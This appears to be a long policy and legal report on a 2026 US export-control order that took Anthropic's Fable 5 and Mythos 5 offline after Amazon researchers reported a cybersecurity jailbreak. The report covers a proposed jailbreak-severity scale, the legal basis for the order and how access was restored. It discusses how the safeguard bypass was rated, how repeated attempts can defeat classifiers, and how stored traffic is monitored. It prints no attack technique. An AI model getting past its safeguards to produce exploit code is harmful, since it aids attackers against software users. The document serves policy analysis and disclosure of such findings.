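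That is a strong result against one known technique, but it is weak evidence about variations on that technique or new ones. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic relies on its other defenses to deal with repeated attempts, including 30 days of stored traffic that it can search for people who keep probing.

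Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic's own tests, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same answer. Rerouting requests this way makes sense if the aim is to keep people away from abilities that only the stronger model has, but it makes less sense as a response to the particular output that Amazon reported.

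The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this but didn't say how many more. Moussouris had predicted in June that any fix would hurt defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she said it had. She added that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they have no way around the blocks. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that within days of the July 1 return, some ordinary users complained of tighter limits on coding tasks and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

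The government's verdict on the safeguards is known only from Anthropic, which wrote that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". In early December, the list of CAISI updates kept by its parent agency, NIST, had no entry on Fable 5's safeguards, though the list included CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Resilient Cyber wrote that CAISI had independently verified the 99 percent figure, but Anthropic did not say that.

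If the paraphrase is accurate, it is awkward for the government because it also covers the old safeguards, which Commerce considered too weak to leave online on June 12. It is also hard to reconcile with a US official's statement to Axios that CAISI and the NSA had sent Anthropic back to do more work. CAISI could consider the safeguards very strong and still want them stronger, but a statement in its own words would make its view clearer.

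No developer could have met a demand for a model that nobody can jailbreak. In June, the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every adversarial prompt, as Resilient Cyber noted. Developers can make jailbreaks rarer, narrower and harder to carry out, but someone still has to decide when the remaining ones are bad enough to act on.

By September, Anthropic had relaxed the rule closest to the original dispute. Fable 5 had gone offline less than three months earlier over a method of getting it to find flaws in code. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a stronger successor, that all users would be able to use the new model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin around other cybersecurity work, but said the new safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at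 launch.

### A scale for jailbreaks

In mid-June there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. By June 18 the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework that would grade such flaws and guide government intervention, according to Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026). On June 30 Anthropic outlined a proposal it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and it published a fuller version a few days later.

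The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
2. Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
3. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
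4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential scores zero.

The four scores add up to a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Graders can raise the level afterward, for example if the jailbreak exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain score is zero, the scoring stops there and the result is CJS-0.

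Neither side has published a score for the Amazon finding. The table applies the draft criteria to each side's version of the facts, so the ratings are approximate.

| Criterion | On Anthropic's facts | On the government's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | High, because the bypass opened dangerous abilities that other models lack |
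| Breadth | Low, with several simple flaws and one demonstration | Unknown, since officials never said what else it worked on |
| Ease of weaponization | Low, because it took several manual steps | Probably low to medium, since officials have not publicly disputed the manual work |
| Discoverability | Zero while Amazon kept it confidential, higher once descriptions became public | High, because Amazon found it within two days and adversaries could do the same |
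| Level | CJS-0 | At least medium, and high or critical if the breadth was large |

The two columns are close on ease of weaponization, and they could converge on discoverability, since Anthropic published a short description of the technique on June 12. The gap between "informational" and something that might justify an emergency comes almost entirely from the first row, the question the missing experiment would have answered. With a severity scale, officials and Anthropic could have seen exactly what they disagreed about, but they would still have needed test results to know who was right.

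Anthropic, whose product Commerce had restricted, had an obvious interest in how this scale turned out. On June 12 it argued that the reported jailbreaks gave attackers no help specific to Mythos. A few weeks later it proposed a rule that ends the scoring at zero when a jailbreak gives no such help. By Anthropic's own account, the reported jailbreaks would therefore score zero.

The idea behind the rule is still sound, and CNAS reached it separately, publishing its own four-part scale on June 26, before Anthropic's outline appeared. The scale rates a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it holds up over long tasks, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people could obtain the method. Abilities that are already available elsewhere rate low on the third measure, much as they do on Anthropic's first criterion. The larger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI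 and the NSA to do the grading, by reproducing each reported jailbreak and trying it on models from across the industry. That would produce the comparison that both sides lacked in June.

Because severity is measured against existing tools, a jailbreak's score can fall as those tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious then, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is reasonable for a single old bug. But it also means that if one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are rated less severe, even though attackers are better off than before.

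### What became of the draft

Security specialists mostly welcomed the proposal but worried about who would control it. Resilient Cyber called the four criteria a solid foundation, but argued that a scale owned by the companies being scored would lack credibility, just as vulnerability scores would if software vendors assigned their own. It called for an independent body to take over the work and suggested OWASP, a software-security organization with its own scoring project. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, so this suggestion was not disinterested either.

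Resilient Cyber also drew on the history of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Federal agencies used those ratings for years to decide what to patch first, but the government eventually dropped that approach because the ratings didn't reflect whether attackers were using a flaw. A jailbreak score could mislead in a similar way, because the same technique is far more serious in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

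In August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) supported the draft and urged other developers to join, which suggests that it was not yet an industry standard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work at AI safety organizations that deal with jailbreaks, said that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models resist jailbreaks. They proposed that an independent clearinghouse grade severity instead.

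Barton-Cooper and Gleave were more impressed by the reporting channel that Anthropic opened alongside the draft. Anyone can submit a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these submissions. Its program for biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks still requires confidentiality, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attributed the difference to the outside pressure that followed the June shutdown.

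Anthropic has kept using the scale's terms. In its September system card, it reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1 and linked to the July draft. Critical is only the top level, so there could still be jailbreaks rated high or below. On the government side, NIST has published draft guidance on evaluating uplift, which Anthropic's first criterion is also meant to measure, and is taking public comments until February 22, 2027.

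## How export-control law was applied to an AI model

The United States had no licensing system for AI models in June 2026, so the Commerce Department used export-control law, which was written for goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Earlier export controls had affected AI mostly by restricting chips and computing power. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the June 12 order as the first use of export controls to limit foreign access to the most capable models, known as frontier models. Within days, lawyers were questioning whether export-control law covers such access.

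### The letter

Commerce did not publish the letter. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), described a copy on June 15. Bloomberg published the text the next day, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

Lutnick's letter to Amodei required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for "an individually-validated license", which Commerce grants case by case, before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement also covered re-exports from one foreign country to another, transfers within a foreign country, and deemed exports. The quotations come from *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

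The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organization not incorporated in the United States. An engineer with a green card could therefore have kept using the models, but a colleague on a work visa could not. Anthropic publicly described the order as covering "any foreign national", a slightly wider group.

Lutnick explained how Anthropic should apply for licenses, set no end date and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Case-by-case licensing suits a company that ships a few machines to a few foreign buyers, but Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. It could not realistically apply for a license for each foreign user, so the requirement was in practice a ban.

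The document was an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license. Such a letter takes effect at once and binds only its recipient. Commerce can also make export rules by publishing a proposal and taking public comments, but that is slower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explained that Commerce has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict American sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers that might be involved in weapons programs. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not single out any buyer and covered every foreigner in the world, a breadth that Just Security called unprecedented.

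One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on civilian technology with military uses. The section allows Commerce to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

The other was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS administers under the Act. It lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

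Reuters and Bloomberg described Lutnick's reasons differently. Reuters reported that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, while Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right if Lutnick repeated the regulation's test without saying how the models met it. Harvard Law Review, which worked from the published text, noted that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

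### Weights, outputs and use

Fable 5 ran on servers that customers reached over the internet, so it was unclear what counted as the export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) lists three possibilities: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any access to the running model. Each interpretation would require licenses for a different group of people.

Weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a private copy of the model. Export law fits weights well because they are an identifiable piece of technology that one party can hand to another, like a blueprint. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called them "the actual technology item itself", and according to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology.

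Customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would not have taken Fable 5 away from any of them. It would have applied to Anthropic employees who work with the weights and are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Over time, it would also make hiring from abroad very difficult for American AI companies.

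Dangerous outputs are closer to what officials said they feared. The statute defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product, software or other technology. Suppose the regulations restrict a certain kind of attack software, and Fable 5 gives someone code needed to build it. That answer might itself be controlled technology, and sending it to a user in another country might be an export. A rule of this kind would affect only foreign users who received such answers, so a programmer in Toronto fixing a web page would not need a license.

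This theory avoids a problem with the broader one, because Anthropic plainly does give the answer to the user. But it does not match Lutnick's letter, which restricted the two models by name and did not mention individual outputs, as Harvard Law Review pointed out. Mayer Brown added that Lutnick never identified the controlled items for which the models were supposedly necessary. The regulations also use "required" where the statute uses "necessary", and "required" may be a harder test to meet.

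A ban on all foreign access can help prevent dangerous outputs only if Anthropic's filters can't block them. Rozenshtein wrote that Commerce would have to defend the ban as a precaution against inadequate safeguards. The order's legality therefore depends partly on the technical dispute over Amazon's finding, because the ban prevented very little if the bypass gave users only what weaker models already offered.

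Anthropic understood the order as a control on any use of the hosted model, which is the reading that reaches the most people. It also covers people without Claude accounts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that had built the models into internal tools, automated agents or sales software that a deemed export could occur whenever a foreign employee's work triggered a request to the model. The employee might not know which model was answering. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as an expansion of laws on technology transfers to cover "the mere usage" of AI models.

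### Whether remote use is an export

Section 734.13 of the regulations limits deemed exports to releases of technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sends a request and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review called it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. If using the model is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreigners' use of it inside the United States.

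In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export controls as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown. Commerce can change how it interprets its own rules, but it left the opinions in place and did not publicly explain why a language model should be treated differently from other software on a remote server.

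In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote on June 30. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treated it as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. The bill suggests this but does not prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

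Commerce's most promising reply is that a foreign company could acquire some of Claude's abilities without obtaining the weights, by training its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this, which is known as distillation, and Commerce could cite those warnings.

Harvard Law Review answered with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code, which people mostly can't. The deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code, even though a foreign person who has it could, with enough work, reconstruct the source code. It would be odd if a chat with Fable 5 counted as a release because it might allow laborious copying, when handing over object code does not count despite the same possibility.

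The comparison is persuasive but imperfect, since distillation may be a much more practical way to copy an AI model than reverse engineering is to copy a program. Even so, the theory would justify controls on accounts that send requests on an industrial scale, but it does little to explain why a Canadian developer who asks a few questions a day should need a license.

Lutnick never abandoned the theory during the dispute that using the model was an export. His June 26 letter exempted approved organizations' foreign employees from licensing for "deemed exports and reexports" of Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). These employees would not have needed an exemption if their use were not an export.

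### A rule for named countries

Even if remote use is an export, the military-intelligence rule was an odd basis for a worldwide control. It applies to a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to require licenses for people from Canada, Britain and every other American ally. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

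The government could argue that narrower limits would not have worked. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that officials enforce ordinary export controls by tracking serial numbers, checking storage sites and visiting buyers to confirm where an item is. None of these checks is possible with a cloud service, where the provider knows a customer mainly through details like an email address and an IP address. R Street gives this as a reason export controls suit AI models badly, but it also helps explain the order's breadth if Commerce believed the risk was severe. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account that appears to belong to someone in France, so blocking only the listed countries would have left an obvious way around the rule.

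That practical argument does not show that the regulation permits a worldwide ban. BIS may use section 744.22(b) to require licenses for "specific" exports that carry an unacceptable risk. The letter covered every export of the models, and Lutnick did not say why each carried an unacceptable risk.

The emerging-technology section avoids this geographic problem but may have a procedural one. Four House members asked Lutnick about this in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026). They wrote that the law requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging and subject to control. Anthropic received its letter on a Friday evening, without prior public notice.

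Kessler, the head of BIS, said at the July budget hearing that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and were not required to, S&P Global reported. A reasonable argument for this position is that Congress allowed "interim" controls, and a stopgap would be of little use if Commerce had to finish a long public process before imposing one. The opposing argument is that even an interim control has to apply to a technology that someone has already identified as emerging.

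Each ground therefore seems to cover a weakness in the other. The military-intelligence rule lets BIS act at once by private letter, but it is limited to particular countries. The emerging-technology section is broader, but it sets out a process that Commerce did not follow. A court would have had to decide whether Lutnick could combine the two to act both immediately and broadly.

### The First Amendment argument

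Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review thought Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption, since anyone could buy Fable 5. It compared the exemption to the Berman Amendment, which bars the government from using its main sanctions law to restrict "informational materials". Both provisions protect the free access to information that the First Amendment guarantees.

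The exemption is a backup to the argument that Anthropic exports nothing when someone uses Fable 5, because the user does not receive the model. If using Fable 5 does count as receiving it, then Anthropic had already given it to the public on June 9, and Commerce was trying to control something widely available. Commerce could reply that selling access to a model is different from publishing it, because Anthropic keeps the model and can cut off any customer. The exemption argument is also much weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners.

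The Berman Amendment itself is probably less useful. One customer that sued the government argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. But the amendment limits the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the two grounds Lutnick cited come from a different statute. Harvard Law Review noted that the export regulations have no such limit.

Export controls can apply to software even if it is considered speech. Encryption developers sued over similar restrictions in the 1990s, and Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, wrote that the debates that followed settled that the government can control intangible code. A free-speech challenge to the June order would need a more specific argument, such as that the government was blocking ordinary, harmless answers to reach a small number of dangerous ones. The facts would support that claim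 well, since fewer than 5 percent of Fable sessions had triggered any safeguard.

### The case for the order

Export law has long covered more than physical goods. An engineer who emails a controlled design abroad can be exporting technology, which the statute defines to include "information, in tangible or intangible form". Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presented a frontier model as the kind of technology that export controls exist to govern, because it has both civilian and military uses.

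The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models". Mayer Brown traced the word to at least 1996 and doubted that it referred to AI. The government's argument doesn't depend on it, though, because model weights are information by any ordinary definition.

A foreign intelligence service could use flaws like the ones Mythos Preview had found to break into American systems. Mayer Brown concluded that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk. That supports the finding of risk under the military-intelligence rule, even if it does not support applying the rule worldwide.

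The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services, so controlling a service that runs on an American server is not inherently unlawful. But Treasury acts under the emergency-powers statute, where Congress used the broader word "transactions". The Harvard Law Review doubted that Commerce could apply Treasury's reading to a law about exports.

No other power was obviously better suited than export-control law to a worldwide ban on using an AI model. If Treasury had issued the order, the Berman Amendment would have applied, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. A separate executive order on threats to American information technology was an even worse fit, because it was meant to stop dangerous imports and requires officials to identify the foreign adversaries involved.

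Another argument for the order is that failing to control a dangerous model can be a permanent mistake. Hoefer contrasted an incremental-risk approach, in which the government asks whether a model gives adversaries something they can't get elsewhere, with a capability-based approach, in which a dangerous ability is enough to justify controls. Anthropic relied on the incremental-risk view when it pointed out that weaker models found the same flaws. The capability-based view is easier to administer because officials don't have to know what every other model can do. It also lets them act before an ability has spread too widely to contain.

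Its weakness is that nearly every leading model has some sensitive ability, so Commerce would need a way to decide which models to restrict. Neither of the provisions Lutnick cited contains a standard written for AI.

Before the text of the letter was public, Rozenshtein assessed the legal framework as a whole and considered the order at least "facially plausible", contrasting it with the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judging by the arguments made since, Commerce had good authority to control the weights, an arguable claim to control dangerous outputs and a weak claim to control all foreign use. The weakest claim had the largest effect, because the restriction on use led Anthropic to take the models offline.

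### Contrast with the AI Diffusion Rule

The federal government had tried to control AI models under export law once before. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set chip export limits by country and put model weights on the list of controlled technologies for the first time. The entry, 4E091, covered weights but did not address whether a whole model counts as technology.

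Under the AI Diffusion Rule, Anthropic might have needed a license to send the weights of a covered model to a French data center. The entry for weights would not have applied to a French programmer who used the model on Anthropic's servers, because the programmer would not have received any weights. Under the June 12 order, however, the programmer's first request would have required a license.

The Biden rule was a published regulation that any developer could read to see whether it applied, while the June order was a letter to one company about two models.

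Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Just Security, the department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it and Reddie says BIS is not enforcing the entry on model weights. The rule's formal status made little practical difference in June 2026, because Commerce had no working control on model weights to apply to Anthropic.

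The administration had therefore given up the control that fit AI models best, and 13 months later it imposed a far broader one on a weaker legal basis. Mayer Brown suggested a public method that the administration could still have used, a temporary category in the regulations called 0Y521. The category covers technologies that do not yet have a permanent entry on the control list. BIS could use it to publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so every developer would know the threshold.

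### Questions from Congress

The four House members sent their letter to Lutnick on June 18. Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu are Democrats from California, Jay Obernolte is a Republican from California and Scott Franklin is a Republican from Florida, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*. They took no position on whether the order was justified. They asked twelve questions:

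1. Was this an is-informed notice under section 744.22(b), and what other legal authority did Commerce rely on?
2. Did Commerce follow the interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies, and if not, what allowed it to skip the process?
3. What facts showed an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence?
4. What technical evaluations supported the decision, and who took part in preparing them?
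5. Do other models, including ones that anyone can download, have the same ability, and did Commerce test them all against the same standard?
6. When did anyone in the executive branch first raise concerns with Anthropic, and through what channel?
7. Did officials first ask Anthropic to pause, restrict or fix the model, and did they give it the facts and a chance to respond?
8. What would persuade Commerce to rescind the license requirement?
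9. What criteria and timetable would Commerce use in deciding whether to restore public access?
10. What criteria and timetable would apply to a license application?
11. Who in the administration would decide whether to restore access?
12. Had Commerce sent similar letters to other AI developers, or did it plan to, and would it go through public rulemaking before applying the control generally?

They asked for answers by June 26 and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. Lutnick allowed the partner release on June 26. No written reply to the twelve questions appears to be public.

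Other sources partly answered some of the questions. Bloomberg's copy of the letter had already answered most of question 1. Kessler testified that Commerce needed no interagency review, which addresses part of question 2 but not the part about public notice. He also named CAISI when a representative asked about technical analysis, which partly answers question 4. On questions 6 and 7, the public still has only the conflicting accounts that officials and company sources gave reporters.

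The controls ended on June 30, which made questions 8 through 11 less urgent but did not answer them. Another developer that received such a letter would still not know how to get the restriction lifted. Question 5 also matters beyond this case, because comparing models against one standard would show whether Commerce was controlling a rare ability or singling out one company.

### Legion's lawsuit

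Anthropic publicly called the June order disproportionate. It also thanked the administration for working with it toward a quick resolution, and it did not challenge the order in court. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225).

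Legion is an American company, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The order therefore covered them both as foreign persons and as people outside the United States. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models and called the harm from losing them "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that AI was advancing too fast for the company to catch up with competitors after a suspension.

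The claim of existential harm is hard to assess from outside, since Claude Opus 4.8 was still available. But MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform". A company that had redesigned its product around Fable 5's abilities might have found it harder to switch back, although it would have had the model for at most three days.

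Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to stop the government from enforcing it during the case. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Its central argument was that letting someone use a hosted model is not a release of technology. Harvard Law Review agreed that neither the export statute nor the regulation easily supports treating such use as a release.

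The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left no order for a judge to suspend. Legion then dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a July 31 notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

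No court has ruled on whether letting a foreign person use a hosted AI model counts as an export. The judgments in Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon concern different laws. Commerce could try the same theory on another model, and the developer or its customers could raise the same objections.

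## What the June 26 letter allowed, and to whom

Anthropic did not challenge the June 12 order in court, so it had to negotiate to restore access to its models. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that US officials had told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed the government's security concerns. Neither side published a standard for deciding when those concerns had been addressed. After two weeks of talks, Lutnick reopened Mythos 5 to a list of American organizations and to Anthropic's foreign staff, and left the other controls in place.

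### The talks

On Saturday, June 13, senior Anthropic executives spent several hours on calls with officials, including Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2026). Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, spoke several times with both men that weekend.

Three of Anthropic's senior technical staff, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, were due at the Commerce Department on Monday, officials told Axios. The company also had meetings scheduled with the CIA and with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. An administration official said that "the immediate crisis was averted" while both models were still offline, so the official apparently thought the shutdown had resolved the crisis.

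After Monday's meeting, an Anthropic spokesperson said both sides were working quickly toward a solution, according to a Bloomberg story in China Daily's *Anthropic holds talks with US in bid to lift curbs* (2026). But by Tuesday, June 16, they had announced no agreement, and it was unclear what one would involve. Sacks had described the government's demand as a request to fix the jailbreak. Ayham Boucher, who directs AI strategy at Cornell University, told Bloomberg that this made the task sound much simpler than it was, because "jailbreak resistance is not like patching a normal software bug".

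The two sides also disagreed about how much work remained. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to prove that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes, according to the US official who described the talks to Axios in July. CAISI and the NSA rejected those changes, which helps explain why the talks took two weeks even though both sides reportedly wanted a quick resolution. The official did not say when the agencies rejected them.

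The number of agencies involved probably slowed the process too. The White House science office and the Treasury Department's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, joined Cairncross and the NSA in the technical discussions. One source told Axios that the government had mobilized quickly and held scores of meetings, with far more agencies than a single technical issue would normally require. The technical work continued while Lutnick and Bessent were with Trump at the G7 summit in France. The agency heads approved Anthropic's changes gradually.

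By June 18 the two sides were also discussing how to handle future cases. Anthropic executives had sent Lutnick a proposal promising closer cooperation with the White House and faster work on security risks, according to an anonymous source in GMT8 Press (2026). The source said the talks were going smoothly but had no timetable for the longer-term changes. By then the two sides were also drafting the joint framework for grading jailbreaks, which would give Anthropic some protection against another shutdown over a finding it considered minor and give officials an agreed basis for acting on a serious one.

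### Brown and Amodei

Lutnick had addressed his June 12 letter to Amodei, the chief executive, but he addressed the June 26 letter to Brown, who by then had met him and other senior officials in person. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Amodei's hands-off role had helped reduce friction. The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group* (2026) notes that Amodei had handled an earlier round of the Mythos dispute himself, meeting Wiles and Bessent.

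A source who spoke to Axios denied that anyone had replaced Amodei, and said that Brown and the company's policy chief, Sarah Heck, became more involved because the discussions had become more technical. Brown could discuss in detail with government specialists how the models behave under stress.

The two versions are compatible, because a chief executive can decide what a company will accept without attending the meetings. Brown's technical knowledge and the officials' irritation with Amodei may well have both played a part. A US official told Axios that Anthropic eventually understood it had to be on the same side as the government to succeed.

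Brown was still appearing alongside Lutnick on September 2, when both attended a G20 meeting on innovation, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). When asked there whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic," and added, "They've done what we asked."

### Preparations for identity checks

Anthropic could in theory have restored the models to Americans without any concession from the government, if it had been able to identify which users were foreign. On June 16 people noticed a revised privacy policy that seemed to be a step toward this. From July 8, it would allow Anthropic to collect an image of a user's government-issued ID, and details such as the ID number and date of birth. BitsMinds presented the change as a way for US citizens to regain access to the two models.

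Other reports claimed that the models had returned around June 18 with mandatory identity checks and blocks based on nationality. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026) found nothing to support this. Both models were still offline on June 22, and Anthropic had announced no such system. Gizmodo described the new requirement as age verification and treated its connection to the export order as speculation.

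The policy shows that Anthropic was preparing to check some users' identities, but not that it planned to use the checks to reopen Fable 5. The checks would have been only a partial solution. The June 12 order depended on citizenship or permanent residence, which many common identity documents do not prove, and checking individual account holders would have missed people who used the models through an employer's software. The government lifted the controls eight days before the new policy took effect.

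### The terms of the letter

Lutnick sent the letter on the afternoon of Friday, June 26, and Semafor reported it that evening. Several other news organizations also saw copies, and the passages they quoted contain most of what is publicly known about its terms.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government on the models' risks had "yielded significant progress", but he did not say that the company had resolved the risks. The letter used "Covered Models" to mean the models under the June 12 order, so the progress applied to Fable 5 as well as Mythos 5. Lutnick did not explain what had changed, and Anthropic did not publicly describe its new classifier until June 30.

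He then found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. This seems to be a judgment about the partners and about Anthropic's ability to monitor them, including through the 30 days of traffic it stores for both models. The safeguards can't have been the cybersecurity classifiers that Amazon's researchers had got past, because Mythos 5 doesn't have Fable 5's cybersecurity limits, and a partner can ask it to find flaws in code. The jailbreak that set off the order therefore had little bearing on Mythos 5, the first model to come back.

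The finding followed a Commerce Department evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. In export control, diversion means a controlled item reaches someone other than its approved recipient. Lutnick had used the same idea to justify the June 12 order, with foreign military intelligence as the feared recipient, according to a Reuters story in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

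With a hosted model, diversion could mean that a spy steals an employee's password, an employee passes the model's answers to someone outside, or a partner turns out to have ties to a foreign government. A short list of American organizations makes such ties less likely and gives Anthropic fewer accounts to watch for stolen passwords and leaks. Some risk remains because foreign hackers often target large American companies. The published passages do not describe what the evaluation found.

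The letter's main provision ended the license requirement for transfers of Mythos 5 to organizations listed in Annex A, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. It covered the same kinds of transfer as the June 12 order, including deemed exports, so foreign employees working in the United States could also use the model.

After June 26, Anthropic did not need a license for anyone covered by Lutnick's exemption. Under the June 12 order, it would have had to apply for individual licenses and wait for Commerce to decide each case. The exemption also removed the practical problem that had led Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. Anthropic no longer had to know the nationality of each person at a listed bank, only that the person worked there.

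As quoted, the exemption did not exclude employees from particular countries. A Chinese citizen on a work visa at a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5 without a license, while the British government still needed one. Commerce seems to have trusted the listed organizations to decide which of their own staff should have the model.

The wording leaves other cases less clear. Lutnick exempted "employees", which may not include a foreign contractor working at a listed company. He also exempted "entities identified in Annex A". If the annex named only an American parent company, a legally separate British subsidiary might still have needed a license. Big banks and technology companies have many contractors and subsidiaries, so their lawyers would have had to settle these questions before the companies gave everyone access.

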